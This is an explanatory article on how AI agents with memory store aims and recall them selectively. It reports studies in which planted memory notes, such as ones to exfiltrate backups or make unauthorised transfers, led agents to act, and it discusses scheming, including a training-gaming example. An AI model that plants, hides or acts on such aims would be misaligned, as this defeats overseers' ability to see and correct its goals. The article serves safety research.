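# Cue-dependent retrieval and dormant aims in AI agents with memory

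## Agents with memory, stored aims and scheming

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. It can search the web, edit files, run commands and send messages, and it usually takes several steps before it returns a result. Many agents also keep notes. The model writes down something that may be useful later, and the surrounding software saves the text so the agent can read it in a later job. The notes soon grow too long to read in full every time, so many systems look up only those that seem relevant to the current request.

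Most of an agent's notes record facts or preferences, but some record something the agent is meant to bring about later. Such a note can play no part in most of the agent's work and then be retrieved when a request resembles it. AI safety researchers have long worried about systems with goals that their developers do not know about. Much of their work places the goal inside the trained model, but a goal can also be stored in an agent's notes.

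### What a session leaves behind

A language model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it does this, and they don't change in ordinary use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a function as memory-free, since anything new after training must come in through the input. Even the earliest chatbots could follow a conversation only because their input included its history as hidden text. A model's context is the input it works from at a given moment, including the user's request and whatever the software adds.

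A session is one conversation or task. When it ends, the model keeps only what was saved to memory. The default instructions for agents built with OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, include the reminder that "mental notes do not survive a restart". Claude Code, a programming agent, also begins every session with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

The memory store, the collection of notes an agent can read in later sessions, does carry over. In both Claude Code and OpenClaw, it consists of ordinary text files. Claude Code reads instructions that users write. By default, it also writes its own notes on topics such as build commands and debugging, saving what seems likely to be useful in a future conversation. An index file loads at the start of each session, up to its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, while longer notes on particular topics stay on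 disk until the agent opens them. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a similar division. A file of durable facts loads at the start of a session, the daily notes for today and yesterday load when the user starts afresh, and the agent searches for older daily notes.

Selective recall therefore applies to older notes, which the agent retrieves only if something leads it to them. It does not apply to a file that loads each time, because the model receives its contents whatever the user asks.

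### Writing, retrieving and responding

Suppose an agent does general office work for a company and sometimes helps with server maintenance. During one maintenance job, it writes a note to keep server 12 running past its planned shutdown. Perhaps a colleague's project still depended on the machine, or the agent misread an email. Over the next few weeks, people ask the agent to summarise contracts, compare hotel prices and clean up spreadsheets. Then someone asks it to switch off every server whose shutdown date has passed.

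Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give a compact formal description of what happens to a note like this. Let M be the memory store and U the user's input in the session where the note originates, including any documents the user attached. A writing step W adds new notes:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session the user supplies a new input U′. A retrieval step R selects notes from the enlarged store, and the language model G produces its response y from the new input and the selected notes:

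y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the formula for y, the store appears only inside R. If R leaves out the note on server 12, the model computes its response as if the note had never existed. This happens with the requests about contracts and hotels. When the request is about shutdown dates, R will probably return the note, the model will receive it along with the request, and server 12 may stay on.

The system searches the store with a query, usually the current request or a search phrase that the agent writes. In relevance-based retrieval, the system scores notes against the query using one of several formulas and places only the most relevant ones in the model's context.

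In some assistants, the model itself saves notes by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to keep, so the model later acts on notes it did not select.

Real systems also edit and delete entries in the store, which the union sign doesn't show. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Evolution includes merging duplicate entries, settling conflicts and discarding entries of little use. Afterwards, the note might read "server 12 is exempt from shutdowns", without the reason, or it might be gone. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) emphasises that reading and writing also form a loop, in which the agent's decisions determine what it writes and what it has written shapes its later decisions. If the agent spares server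 12 once and records that it did so, the next search about servers can find two notes.

The timing of memory searches also affects what an agent retrieves. Some systems search once, when a task begins, and others search again as the work goes on. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks in web applications, notes that a query built from the opening instruction alone can miss information needed in a later step. A stored note may therefore not reach the agent before the decision it concerns. For example, a request to cut this month's hosting bill does not mention shutdowns, but an hour into the work the agent may be deciding what to do with server 12. Whether it retrieves the note at that stage depends on whether the system searches again.

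### In the store, in context, in control

Three facts about server 12 are easy to confuse: the store contains the note, the model has the note in its context, and the aim of keeping the server on is guiding what the agent does.

The note is a stored aim for as long as it is in the store. A stored aim is a note that states or implies something the agent is to bring about in later sessions. Anyone who opens the file can read the note, but the model has no access to it until it is retrieved. In the formal scheme of Hu and colleagues, the memory signal may be absent when the agent acts.

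A stored aim is dormant in a session if it is missing from the model's context but retrieval would bring it back in some other session. A matching context is a session whose query is close enough to the aim to retrieve it. For example, a note about keeping a server running is dormant while the agent compares hotels, but stops being dormant when somebody mentions shutdown dates. If an overseer asked the agent to list its plans during the hotel session, it might give a sincere answer that didn't mention the server. It might answer differently if asked whether it meant to keep any servers running, because the question itself could act as a query and retrieve the note.

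An agent may not follow a note even when the note is in its context. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memory files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. The model may read that server 12 should stay on, see that the head of operations has just asked for it to be switched off, and switch it off. OpenClaw advises that notes which bear on later action should state the condition under which they apply, when they expire and, if it affects their authority, who is behind them. A note that ends "until the migration is finished in May" gives the model grounds for disregarding it in June that the instruction alone would not. Pulipaka and colleagues measure retrieval and use separately, and count use only among cases in which the note was in context, so a high retrieval rate does not imply a high rate of use.

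Agents also have goals that never passed through the memory store, which come from the user's request, the developer's standing instructions or training. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* uses separate terms in its equations for the agent's active goals and for retrieved memory. A stored aim enters through the memory term and becomes an active goal once the model treats it as part of the assignment.

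### Beyond-episode goals and scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) set out much of the vocabulary for goals that extend beyond the current task. It examines whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later.

Training scores what a model does and makes small changes to its weights based on the score. Carlsmith defines an episode, roughly, as the stretch of time whose aftermath a model can ignore without being penalised in training. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after that point. For a deployed agent, the natural counterpart of the episode is the session, so a goal is beyond-episode if it concerns what happens after the session ends. Keeping server 12 running next month qualifies, as does a harmless reminder to renew a security certificate in June.

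Carlsmith warns that an episode's boundary depends on what training actually rewards, not on what the engineers call an episode. If a developer trained an agent over a chain of sessions that shared a memory store, and rewarded it for how the last session turned out, the whole chain would be one episode.

Scheming is a much narrower idea. In a broad and common usage it means covertly pursuing a misaligned goal, one that the people responsible for the system did not intend, while hiding this from overseers. Carlsmith's own sense is narrower again: a schemer games its training as a way of gaining power for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith lists three prerequisites:

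- situational awareness, meaning that the model understands that it is a model in training, what the training will reward and how the world works in general;
- a beyond-episode goal;
- a strategy of seeking reward on the episode because the model expects this to bring power, and power to serve the goal.

Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a toy example from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Trainers reward a robot for going to location A, but its own long-term goal is to reach location B. The robot goes to A throughout training so that training won't change its goal, then goes to B once that threat has passed.

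In both of Carlsmith's accounts, beyond-episode goals come from training, which may instil them by accident or because models with such goals earn more reward. Carlsmith allows that the systems that matter most could be "language model agents" instead of single models, and these agents differ partly in having a memory store. With a store, a goal can outlast a session without being in the weights. In the formal account in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), memory affects behaviour through the retrieval term, and the weights do not change.

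According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, one reason developers build memory into agents is to store explicit goals that persist, so the agents are less likely to drift from them over long tasks. An agent that forgot its task overnight would be of little use for work that takes several days. The same memory can also preserve an aim that nobody intended.

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) was an early argument that memory matters for safety. Herd argues that developers have strong economic reasons to give agents memory, since a person who cannot form new memories can do simple office tasks from instructions but is hard to employ for much else. Most of what an agent then learns only helps it pursue the same goals better, but a few new beliefs change what those goals amount to. In Herd's example, an agent concludes that some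 animals or AIs count as people and stores that conclusion. Its trained values of being helpful, harmless and honest towards people now apply to a different set of beings, although its weights have not changed.

In April 2025, Herd had little evidence beyond anecdotes, such as reports of ChatGPT instances that claimed to be self-aware, and knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. Such agents are now in ordinary use. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) showed that even without an outside attacker, notes an agent writes itself can carry a misaligned goal into a later session, where another instance acts on it. However, they induced the goal by prompting and loaded the full memory every time, so the experiment did not test selective recall.

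### Aims that most sessions do not show

Herd was concerned with beliefs that accumulate and gradually change an agent as a whole. Selective recall suggests a less uniform effect. Commenting on Herd's post, gwern relayed users' impressions that ChatGPT's new personalisation feature either knew something from another session or did not, with nothing in between, and seemed to draw on only a few other sessions at a time. gwern took this as a sign of retrieval. An aim stored in such a system would alter the agent's conduct only in some sessions.

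Measurement can show whether selective recall produces aims that do not appear in most sessions. It is harder to decide whether this would count as scheming. While the server agent compares hotels, it conceals nothing, because nothing in its context mentions server 12. Someone who watched fifty such sessions would see no trace of the aim, just as they would with a skilled schemer, but the agent deceived no one. In the shutdown session, the agent might report that it left server 12 on because of an old note, or it might say nothing about it. Only the silence begins to look like scheming, and it could still be an oversight. The answer also depends heavily on whether the theory in question is about coherent misalignment, in which the agent pursues the same goal across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on a narrow set.

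Most direct measurements concern planted memories, which an experimenter or attacker put into the store, rather than notes the agent wrote during ordinary work. The main ones come from Pulipaka and colleagues, who gave assistants fabricated memories and then opened new sessions, half on related topics and half on unrelated ones. Planting lets researchers choose the aim and repeat the test many times. A search that compares only wording will also treat a planted note and a genuine one alike if the text is the same. But researchers cannot use planted notes to estimate how often agents write such aims on their own, or to tell whether the notes agents do write resemble the ones researchers invent.

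## How a retrieval system decides what an agent recalls

The simplest systems use a short calculation on the text of the notes and the query to determine whether to return a stored note.

### From text to a ranking

An embedding model first turns every note into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The model is a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so "turn off the machine" lands near "power down the computer" although the two share hardly any words. Among the models that OpenClaw can use, Google's Gemini embedding model gives each text 3,072 numbers by default and Amazon's Titan V2 gives 1,024, according to OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference*. The system can compute the vectors of its notes in advance, so in a new session it only has to convert the query.

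To compare the query's vector q with a note's vector m, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, which stops a vector from scoring higher just because its numbers are larger. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

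A high similarity score indicates that two texts share a topic, not that they agree. "Keep server 12 on" and "switch off server 12" have nearly the same subject, so an embedding model will usually place them close together. A request that conflicts with a stored aim can therefore be one of the best cues for retrieving it.

The system then sorts the notes by score and keeps the k highest, where the developer sets k. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the software puts the retrieved text in front of the rest of the agent's context.

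Under this top-k rule, the condition for recalling a stored aim is exact. Let a be the aim, M the memory store and s(m, q) the score of note m for query q. Leaving ties aside, the system recalls a if and only if

|{m ∈ M : s(m, q) > s(a, q)}| < k

The system retrieves the aim only if fewer than k notes score higher. It can therefore return a poor match if the other notes match even worse, and leave out a good match if k others are better.

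Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a larger k by planting random codes in users' past messages and then trying to make the agent repeat them. With Gemma 3 12B as the model and raw messages in the store, increasing k from 1 to 6 raised the share of codes they recovered from 0.47 to about 0.90. The agent also answered more ordinary questions about the user correctly, with the share rising from 0.46 to 0.66. When the system stored summaries instead of raw messages, recovery no longer varied with k, because no search can return a code that the summary left out. A larger k can't recover an aim that was left out either, but these figures do not carry over to aims, because a summary probably loses a random code more easily than a meaningful instruction.

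### The same aim in a small and a large store

Suppose the note reads "Keep server 12 running past its planned shutdown" and the system uses k = 5. The table shows this note's results for four requests, once in a store of 5 notes and once in a store of 500. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Query | Similarity to the aim | Rank among 5 notes | Rank among 500 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off every server whose shutdown date has passed | 0.72 | 1 (recalled) | 1 (recalled) |
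| List the servers due for maintenance this month | 0.55 | 1 (recalled) | 4 (recalled) |
| Cut this month's hosting bill | 0.34 | 2 (recalled) | 38 (not recalled) |
| Compare hotel prices in Lisbon | 0.08 | 5 (recalled) | 340 (not recalled) |

The system retrieves five notes, and the small store contains only five, so the aim reaches the model even during the hotel search, where it ranks last. In the large store, the aim has to rank in the top 1% of notes to be retrieved. It does for the two requests about servers. For the hosting bill, 37 notes on invoices, budgets and suppliers score higher, so the aim stays dormant.

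The note and its similarity to each query are the same in both cases. An aim from an agent's first week can therefore be present in every session at first and fall dormant as the store fills up. Deleting notes can have the opposite effect. If someone deletes the old invoices, a request about the hosting bill may start to retrieve the aim again. Store size also affects how to interpret experiments. The summarised stores that Chen and colleagues used held at most six pieces of text each, so a search with k = 6 returned everything. Similarly, a stored aim will appear in far more sessions if an agent is tested when it is new and has only a few notes than if it is tested after a year of work.

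Some systems add a minimum score, or threshold, τ, so the aim must also satisfy s(a, q) ≥ τ. With τ = 0.3, the small store no longer returns the aim for the hotel search but still returns it for the hosting bill. The large store already returned it for neither query, because it ranked too low. With τ = 0.6, only the shutdown request retrieves the aim from either store. With a threshold, an aim can therefore be dormant even in an agent with very few notes. The right threshold depends on the embedding model, since some models give fairly high scores even to unrelated texts.

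The *Configuration Reference* for a memory plugin for OpenClaw gives a default threshold of 0.3, a limit of 10 memories, and a cap of 800 tokens (words or parts of words) on the text recalled per turn. Such a cap can exclude a memory that meets the threshold and falls within the 10-memory limit, if longer memories ranked above it have used up the space.

None of these conditions concerns whether a note is still valid. *From Storage to Experience* points out that knowledge can remain highly relevant in meaning after it has stopped being true. A note to keep server 12 on until May will match a request about shutdowns as well in June as it did in April.

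### Matching the words or the situation

Standard retrieval systems compare the query with the wording of a stored note, so returning to the situation in which an agent wrote down an aim does not by itself make the agent recall it. If the agent wrote a note about a server on a Friday, during a migration, at the request of a colleague called Priya, the note's vector reflects none of this unless the text mentions it. In psychology, the principle of encoding specificity ties human recall to the circumstances of learning. It has a counterpart in these systems only to the extent that the note recorded those circumstances.

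As a result, two wordings of the same aim have different cues. Suppose Priya's forecasts run on server 12, and the agent had instead written "Do not interrupt Priya's forecasts before May". Following that note would also keep the server on. But a request to switch off old servers is close to the first wording and far from the second, while a request to draft an email to Priya is close to the second and far from the first. The agent's wording thus affects which later sessions are matching contexts, and any process that rewrites notes can change which sessions match.

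Searching by keyword also changes which cues retrieve a memory. In *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026), a language model writes the search query and chooses among three modes. The model's instructions recommend matching by meaning for paraphrases and implicit context, by keyword for exact names, places and quoted phrases, and by a hybrid of the two for requests that need both.

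By default, OpenClaw combines vector similarity, weighted 0.7, with BM25, weighted 0.3. BM25 is a formula that scores shared words and counts rare ones more heavily. Suppose a request has a vector similarity of 0.34 to the server note. If no words match, the combined score is 0.7 × 0.34, or about 0.24. If the request contains "server 12" and earns a full keyword score of 1, the total is about 0.54. An exact name can therefore retrieve a note that vector similarity alone would miss. In some configurations, OpenClaw falls back on keywords when the embedding service is unavailable, and during that time a paraphrase of the aim may not retrieve it.

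Some designs store part of the situation in which a memory was formed. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel with language-model agents, matches memories by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time. An agent can then recall a memory because it is in the same part of town, even if the current task is worded differently.

A more thorough attempt is STITCH, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent*, published in January. As the agent works, a language model attaches three kinds of label to each step:

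- the thematic scope, which names the larger activity, such as "Day 2 Itinerary";
- the event type, which names the operation, such as a price inquiry;
- the key entity types, which name the kinds of detail that matter, such as price or rating.

STITCH also rewrites vague references before storing them, so "book it" becomes a sentence with the name of the hotel. When a query comes in, a language model reads the query and the existing labels, then picks the labels a useful memory should have. STITCH ranks memories by how many of these labels they have and uses similarity of wording only to break ties.

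The office agent's note might have the scope "server migration", the event type "postponing a shutdown" and the entity types "server" and "date". A request to cut the hosting bill could now retrieve it, if the model connects the bill with the migration. A request to switch off machines in an unrelated test environment might not, even if its wording closely matched the note's. The aim still depends on a cue, which is now the kind of activity rather than the wording of the request.

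Yang and colleagues tested STITCH with questions about long simulated histories of travel planning and debate, in which the same names recurred in different contexts. They scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing items. In the longest histories, about 17 times as long as the shortest, STITCH scored 0.59 and the best of its 13 competitors scored 0.24. The score for retrieval with one of OpenAI's embedding models fell from 0.32 in the shortest histories to 0.20 in the longest. Most of STITCH's advantage came from the thematic scope label, without which its score in the longest histories dropped to 0.21.

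These tests used questions about facts, not aims, and three competitors did better than STITCH on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ordinary conversations. The labelling also goes wrong quite often. In 78.4% of the cases that Yang and colleagues judged, the model picked labels that were plausible given the history but that the question alone did not support. An error like this could leave a stored aim dormant in a matching session or bring it into the wrong one.

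### Recency and importance

A system can also favour some notes regardless of the query. The best-known formula for this comes from *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023), which filled a simulated village with characters run by ChatGPT. Each memory received the score

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and a description of the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when it creates the memory; cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Recency is 0.995 to the power of h, where h is the number of simulated hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. The system rescales all three to between 0 and 1, and Park and colleagues set every weight α to 1. Similarity to the situation therefore supplies at most a third of the maximum score.

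This can bring an aim into sessions that have nothing to do with it. Suppose, for illustration, that the user is comparing hotels and the server note has rescaled scores of 0.1 for relevance, 0.9 for recency and 1 for importance, which total 2.0. An old note on the user's favourite hotel has scores of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, which total 1.4, so the server note ranks higher.

Different weights can reverse that order. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the formula for programming agents, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. On the same values, the hotel note would rank first, by 3.35 to 2.75. In that version, the model also rates importance by how relevant a memory will be to future software work, so an aim that sounds important but is unrelated to the code should gain little from the importance term.

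Recency is measured from the last time the agent retrieved a memory, so one recall makes another more likely for a while, whatever the topic. If a dormant aim goes unretrieved, its recency term, before rescaling, falls to about 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after 30 days. From then on, the aim needs a close match to the query or a high importance rating to be retrieved.

Park and colleagues' agents also searched their memories without waiting for an event in the village to prompt them. Two or three times a simulated day, an agent listed questions raised by its recent experiences, used them as queries and stored its conclusions as new memories. An agent could therefore recall an aim without an outside cue, and the conclusion it drew from that aim would have its own wording, so different cues could retrieve it.

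According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. OpenClaw's default search is an exception because it has no importance term and recency is switched off. If the user turns recency on, the scores of dated notes halve every 30 days. The score of an aim stored in the main memory file, or in any other undated file in the memory folder, never decays with age.

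### Notes that a model selects and files that always load

In other designs, a language model selects the notes. Pulipaka and colleagues compared such a memory-managing agent with semantic retrieval and with placing everything in context. A model can make connections that similarity scores miss. For example, it may infer that server 12 matters to a request to reduce the hosting bill because the server appears on that bill. A note can therefore be retrieved in more contexts, but those contexts are harder to predict because the model's selection can depend on its instructions and vary between runs.

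Claude Code keeps an always-loaded index with one line for each of its longer notes, and the model decides from these lines which files to open. The wording of a line therefore affects whether an aim recorded in the note is in context. If the line reads "server 12: exempt from shutdowns", the substance of the aim is in context in every session, even if the model never opens the file. With a line like "infrastructure notes", the aim stays out of context until the model has some reason to open the file.

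CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's file of user-written instructions, loads in full up to 4 MiB, so an aim in it is never dormant in the main conversation. Anthropic recommends moving instructions that apply to only one part of a project into path-scoped rules, which load when the agent reads a file whose path matches a pattern. The file path is then the cue, so a rule attached to the folder of shutdown scripts would load whenever the agent read one of those scripts, however the user phrased the request.

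Always-loaded memory has gaps too. Claude Code drops the part of the index that exceeds the size limit, after warning the model to shorten it. Most of the helper agents it delegates work to do not receive the main conversation's automatic notes. The main agent might know that server 12 should stay on but give the shutdown job to a helper that does not know this.

### What current assistants use

Most current assistants combine always-loaded and selective memory, according to their makers' documentation. The table draws on Anthropic's page on Claude Code and its *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* for the Claude apps. It also uses OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *Memories* for the programming agent Codex, and OpenClaw's own documentation.

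| Assistant | Meant to apply in every session | Recalled selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md; the first part of the memory index | Topic files, when the model opens them; path-scoped rules, when it reads matching files |
| Claude apps | In the older design, a summary of past chats | Past chats, through a search that the user can prompt |
| ChatGPT | Custom instructions | Details from past chats, files and connected apps, when likely to improve a response |
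| Codex | AGENTS.md, a file of instructions | Notes generated from earlier sessions |
| OpenClaw | The main memory file | Older daily notes, through hybrid search |

The newer memory in the Claude apps consists of separate topics, which Claude saves during a chat and can use in the next one. Anthropic does not say how topics are selected for a conversation, so it is unclear how often an aim saved as a topic would be dormant. The older design, still available to Enterprise customers, gives the same summary to every new conversation outside a project, so any aim in the summary is in context whatever the user asks. In both designs, each project has a separate memory, so an aim saved in one project stays out of the others, even if a request there matches it word for word.

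In its advice to users, OpenAI distinguishes information that should always be available from information that is recalled selectively. The help article *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because ChatGPT does not remember every detail of past chats. For Codex, OpenAI recommends putting rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md and treating memories as "a helpful local recall layer".

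OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process in ChatGPT's newer memory that combines information from many chats and updates it over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. This process could retire an expired aim, but it could also reword one that still applies and so change which cues retrieve it. Users can also tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when, in effect setting cues by hand.

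### Deciding to search

Often an agent does not search its memory, though the examples so far have assumed that it does. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when this is likely to help. OpenClaw's *Active memory* describes most memory systems as reactive, because they rely on the main agent to decide when to search or on the user to ask for a search.

This adds a second cue to the first. The session has to give the agent a reason to search, and the search has to return the aim. For sessions of a given kind, the retrieval rate is the product of two shares:

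retrieval rate = (share with a search) × (share of those searches that return the aim)

If, again for illustration, an agent searched its memory in 60% of shutdown sessions and 90% of those searches returned the server note, the retrieval rate would be 54%. In the other 46% of sessions, the agent would switch the server off without having seen the note, even though the request closely matched it.

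OpenClaw has an optional helper agent, meant to reduce such misses, that can search memory before the main agent replies. By default, the helper runs only if the user's message asks about the past and a simpler, rule-based check has found no strong match. If the link between the message and the stored notes is weak, the helper returns nothing. "What did we decide about server 12?" asks about an earlier conversation, but "Switch off every server whose shutdown date has passed" does not, so the second message won't retrieve the note unless the rule-based check finds it or the main agent decides to search.

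## How often planted aims are recalled and acted on

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues published the most direct measurement so far of how recall of a stored aim depends on the request. They planted notes and measured a retrieval rate and a use rate. The retrieval rate is the share of sessions of a given kind in which the system recalls the note. The use rate is the share of sessions with the note in context in which the note changes what the assistant does. The two rates have to be measured separately because someone watching the assistant can't tell whether the system left the note out or the model read it and disregarded it.

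### Related and unrelated sessions

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 400 planted goals on six models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Half were conversational goals, meant to influence what the assistant says, typically through a note that the user prefers one brand of cola, distrusts official inflation figures or has diabetes. The other half were action goals, about what an agent does with its tools, such as copying an online shop's backups to an outside address or leaving a liability clause out of job offer letters. The action goals are stored aims in the full sense because each gives the agent something to do in later sessions, but many of the conversational goals are closer to false facts about the user.

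Pulipaka and colleagues tested each model in 100 related and 100 unrelated sessions for each kind of goal. For the related conversations, a language model wrote three to six user turns that touched on the goal's topic, and a second model removed any that gave the goal away. The unrelated conversations were based on questions from WildChat, a collection of real chat logs. For the action goals, the agent worked in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw, with a user profile, a memory file and documents for the task. To create the unrelated tasks, the researchers shuffled requests and documents among the workspaces but left the memory files in place. For example, an agent with the note about offer letters might have to check warehouse stock levels.

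In the main test, a separate language model, GPT-OSS-20B, read the request and the whole store and picked the notes it judged useful. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the six models.

| Kind of goal | Measure | Related sessions | Unrelated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Retrieval rate | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversational | Use rate | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Action | Retrieval rate | 94–98% | 13–18% |
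| Action | Use rate | 60–89% | 6–17% |

With this retrieval method, both kinds of goal were strongly cue-dependent. The memory manager recalled the note in at least 90% of related sessions and in less than 20% of unrelated ones. (For GPT-5.5 on unrelated action tasks, the main text gives 13% and an appendix gives 19%, but the difference matters little.) The use rate fell just as sharply in unrelated sessions.

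No model was consistently the most or least susceptible. GPT-5.4 had the lowest use rate in related conversations, at 42%, but its rate with action goals was 83%, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Pulipaka and colleagues explain the drop in use with what they call contextual assimilation. A model follows a planted note most readily when it looks like useful background to the task, such as a preference or a workflow rule, because the model can then follow the note and still do what the user asked. Opportunity probably matters too, since an agent can't drop a clause from an offer letter in a session with no offer letter. Some of the low use rate in unrelated sessions may therefore have nothing to do with the model's judgement.

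Pulipaka and colleagues measured the use rates in the table with the note in context every time, including in sessions where the memory manager would have left it out. The rates therefore show how often a model acts on a misplaced note, not how often it acts on a note the manager has chosen. They also followed individual notes through every stage, which allows a rough comparison. For four of the models, the manager picked planted action notes in 55 unrelated sessions, and the agents acted on 13 of them, or 24%. When the same set of notes was always in context, the agents acted on 39 of 311, or 13%. The manager may tend to pick notes that an agent would also find applicable. If so, multiplying the two rates in the table would understate how often agents recall and act on a planted aim in unrelated work, but 13 cases are too few to settle this.

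The headline figure of 60–89% is easy to misread for the same reason. It measures how often agents used a note on related tasks when the note was already in context. But in the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Pulipaka and colleagues describe it as a share of successful injections, meaning notes that reached the store.

### When the note is nearly always in context

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested ordinary top-k retrieval with no minimum score. They enlarged each store to 40 to 60 notes, taking the harmless ones from *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on the misuse of long-term memories in conversation. Retrieval rates differed greatly between the two kinds of goal.

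| Retrieval method | Conversational, related | Conversational, unrelated | Action, related | Action, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 notes | 97–99% | 34–44% | 100% | 99% |
| Top 5 notes | 90–92% | 3–6% | 100% | 98–99% |

For conversational goals, a search that returned five notes was about as selective as the memory manager. It included the planted note 3–6% of the time, compared with 8–13% for a random draw of five notes from such a store, so the search ranked the planted note lower than chance would. A search that returned 15 notes included it 34–44% of the time, but a random draw of 15 would include it 25–38% of the time, so most of the search's rate is probably due to the number of notes returned.

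Whatever the request, a planted action goal was almost always among the five best matches. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between the notes and the requests agents receive, since both read like work instructions. The planted note probably also had few similar notes to compete with. *PersistBench* was designed for conversational assistants and its memories hold information about the user, so the planted note may often have been the only work instruction in the store. An agent that had done office work for a year would have many such notes, and a request about stock levels would match some of them better than it would match a planted rule about offer letters.

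Under these conditions the model has the note in its context, so the aim is not strictly dormant. Yet agents acted on misplaced action notes in only 6–17% of unrelated sessions. An aim can therefore fail to affect an agent's behaviour either because the system does not recall the note or because the model receives it and does not use it.

The difference matters when conditions change. If retrieval leaves the server note out of a hotel search, the model cannot act on it, however the model was trained. If the note is in context and the model does not act on it, the outcome depends on how that model interprets the task, and a new model or a slightly different request could change it. The agent's honest answers would also differ, since an agent with the note in context could mention server 12 if asked during the hotel search whether it had any standing instructions.

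Models seldom gave this information unprompted. Across related and unrelated tasks, agents did not act on the planted action goal in 654 runs. They ignored it in 558 of these and refused in 86, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 49 of the refusals. An ignored note stays in the memory store, and the next request may be more relevant to it.

### Competition from other notes

The memory stores in these tests were small and did not change. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that examines what happens to a planted instruction as the agent keeps working and its memory grows. The agent completes a series of tasks, one per session, in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Before each session the system retrieves notes relevant to the request, and afterwards it records what happened. In the first session the agent encounters one planted instruction,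 such as to transfer $10 to a certain account or to recommend a certain hotel.

The benchmark covers five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of facts, and Mem0 extracts short facts from each session. Memora stores facts with links to fuller records of the sessions they came from. Letta combines searchable archives with a core memory that the model always receives.

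Yang and colleagues measure three things that correspond closely to the rates defined above:

- the retrieval success rate, which is the share of later sessions in which the recalled material contains the instruction, whether word for word, reworded or in part;
- task-level behavioural reach, the share of all later sessions in which the agent carries the instruction out, which is an expression rate;
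- reach given retrieval, the same share among only those sessions in which the system recalled the instruction, which is a use rate.

The expression rate is the product of the other two measures. A fourth, behavioural reach, is the share of whole runs in which the agent carries out the instruction at least once after the first session.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of competition by running 31 mixed series of 5 to 60 tasks, each with four different instructions. They then repeated the runs after loading the memory with an average of 48 harmless conversations. Each arrow in the table points from the result without these conversations to the result with them.

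| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Expression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% → 38% | 12% → 12% | 8.2% → 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13% → 5% | 21% → 29% | 2.7% → 1.5% |
| Letta | 56% → 8% | 26% → 0% | 14.3% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% → 19% | 17% → 13% | 6.4% → 2.6% |
| Memora | 74% → 44% | 11% → 12% | 8.4% → 5.3% |

Retrieval fell in all five systems, although the tasks were the same. In A-MEM and Memora the use rate barely changed, so the agents acted on the instruction less often almost entirely because it was retrieved less often. The rise in Graphiti's use rate is based on only about 140 sessions. Mem0's retrieval rates are low partly because it stored the instruction in only about half of the runs, and the measure counts the other runs as retrieval failures.

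Letta's results changed the most. Without the history, it still recalled the instruction in more than half of sessions after 30 further tasks, probably because the instruction had reached the core memory, which loads in every session. With the history, Letta recalled the instruction in about 200 sessions, but the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing notes influenced what Letta promoted to core memory and how it summarised new material. In such a system, early notes may determine whether an aim loads in every session or is retrieved only by a search.

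Per-session rates can also understate how widespread the effect was. With the history loaded, agents using Memora carried out the instruction in 5.3% of later sessions, but 45% of runs contained at least one such session.

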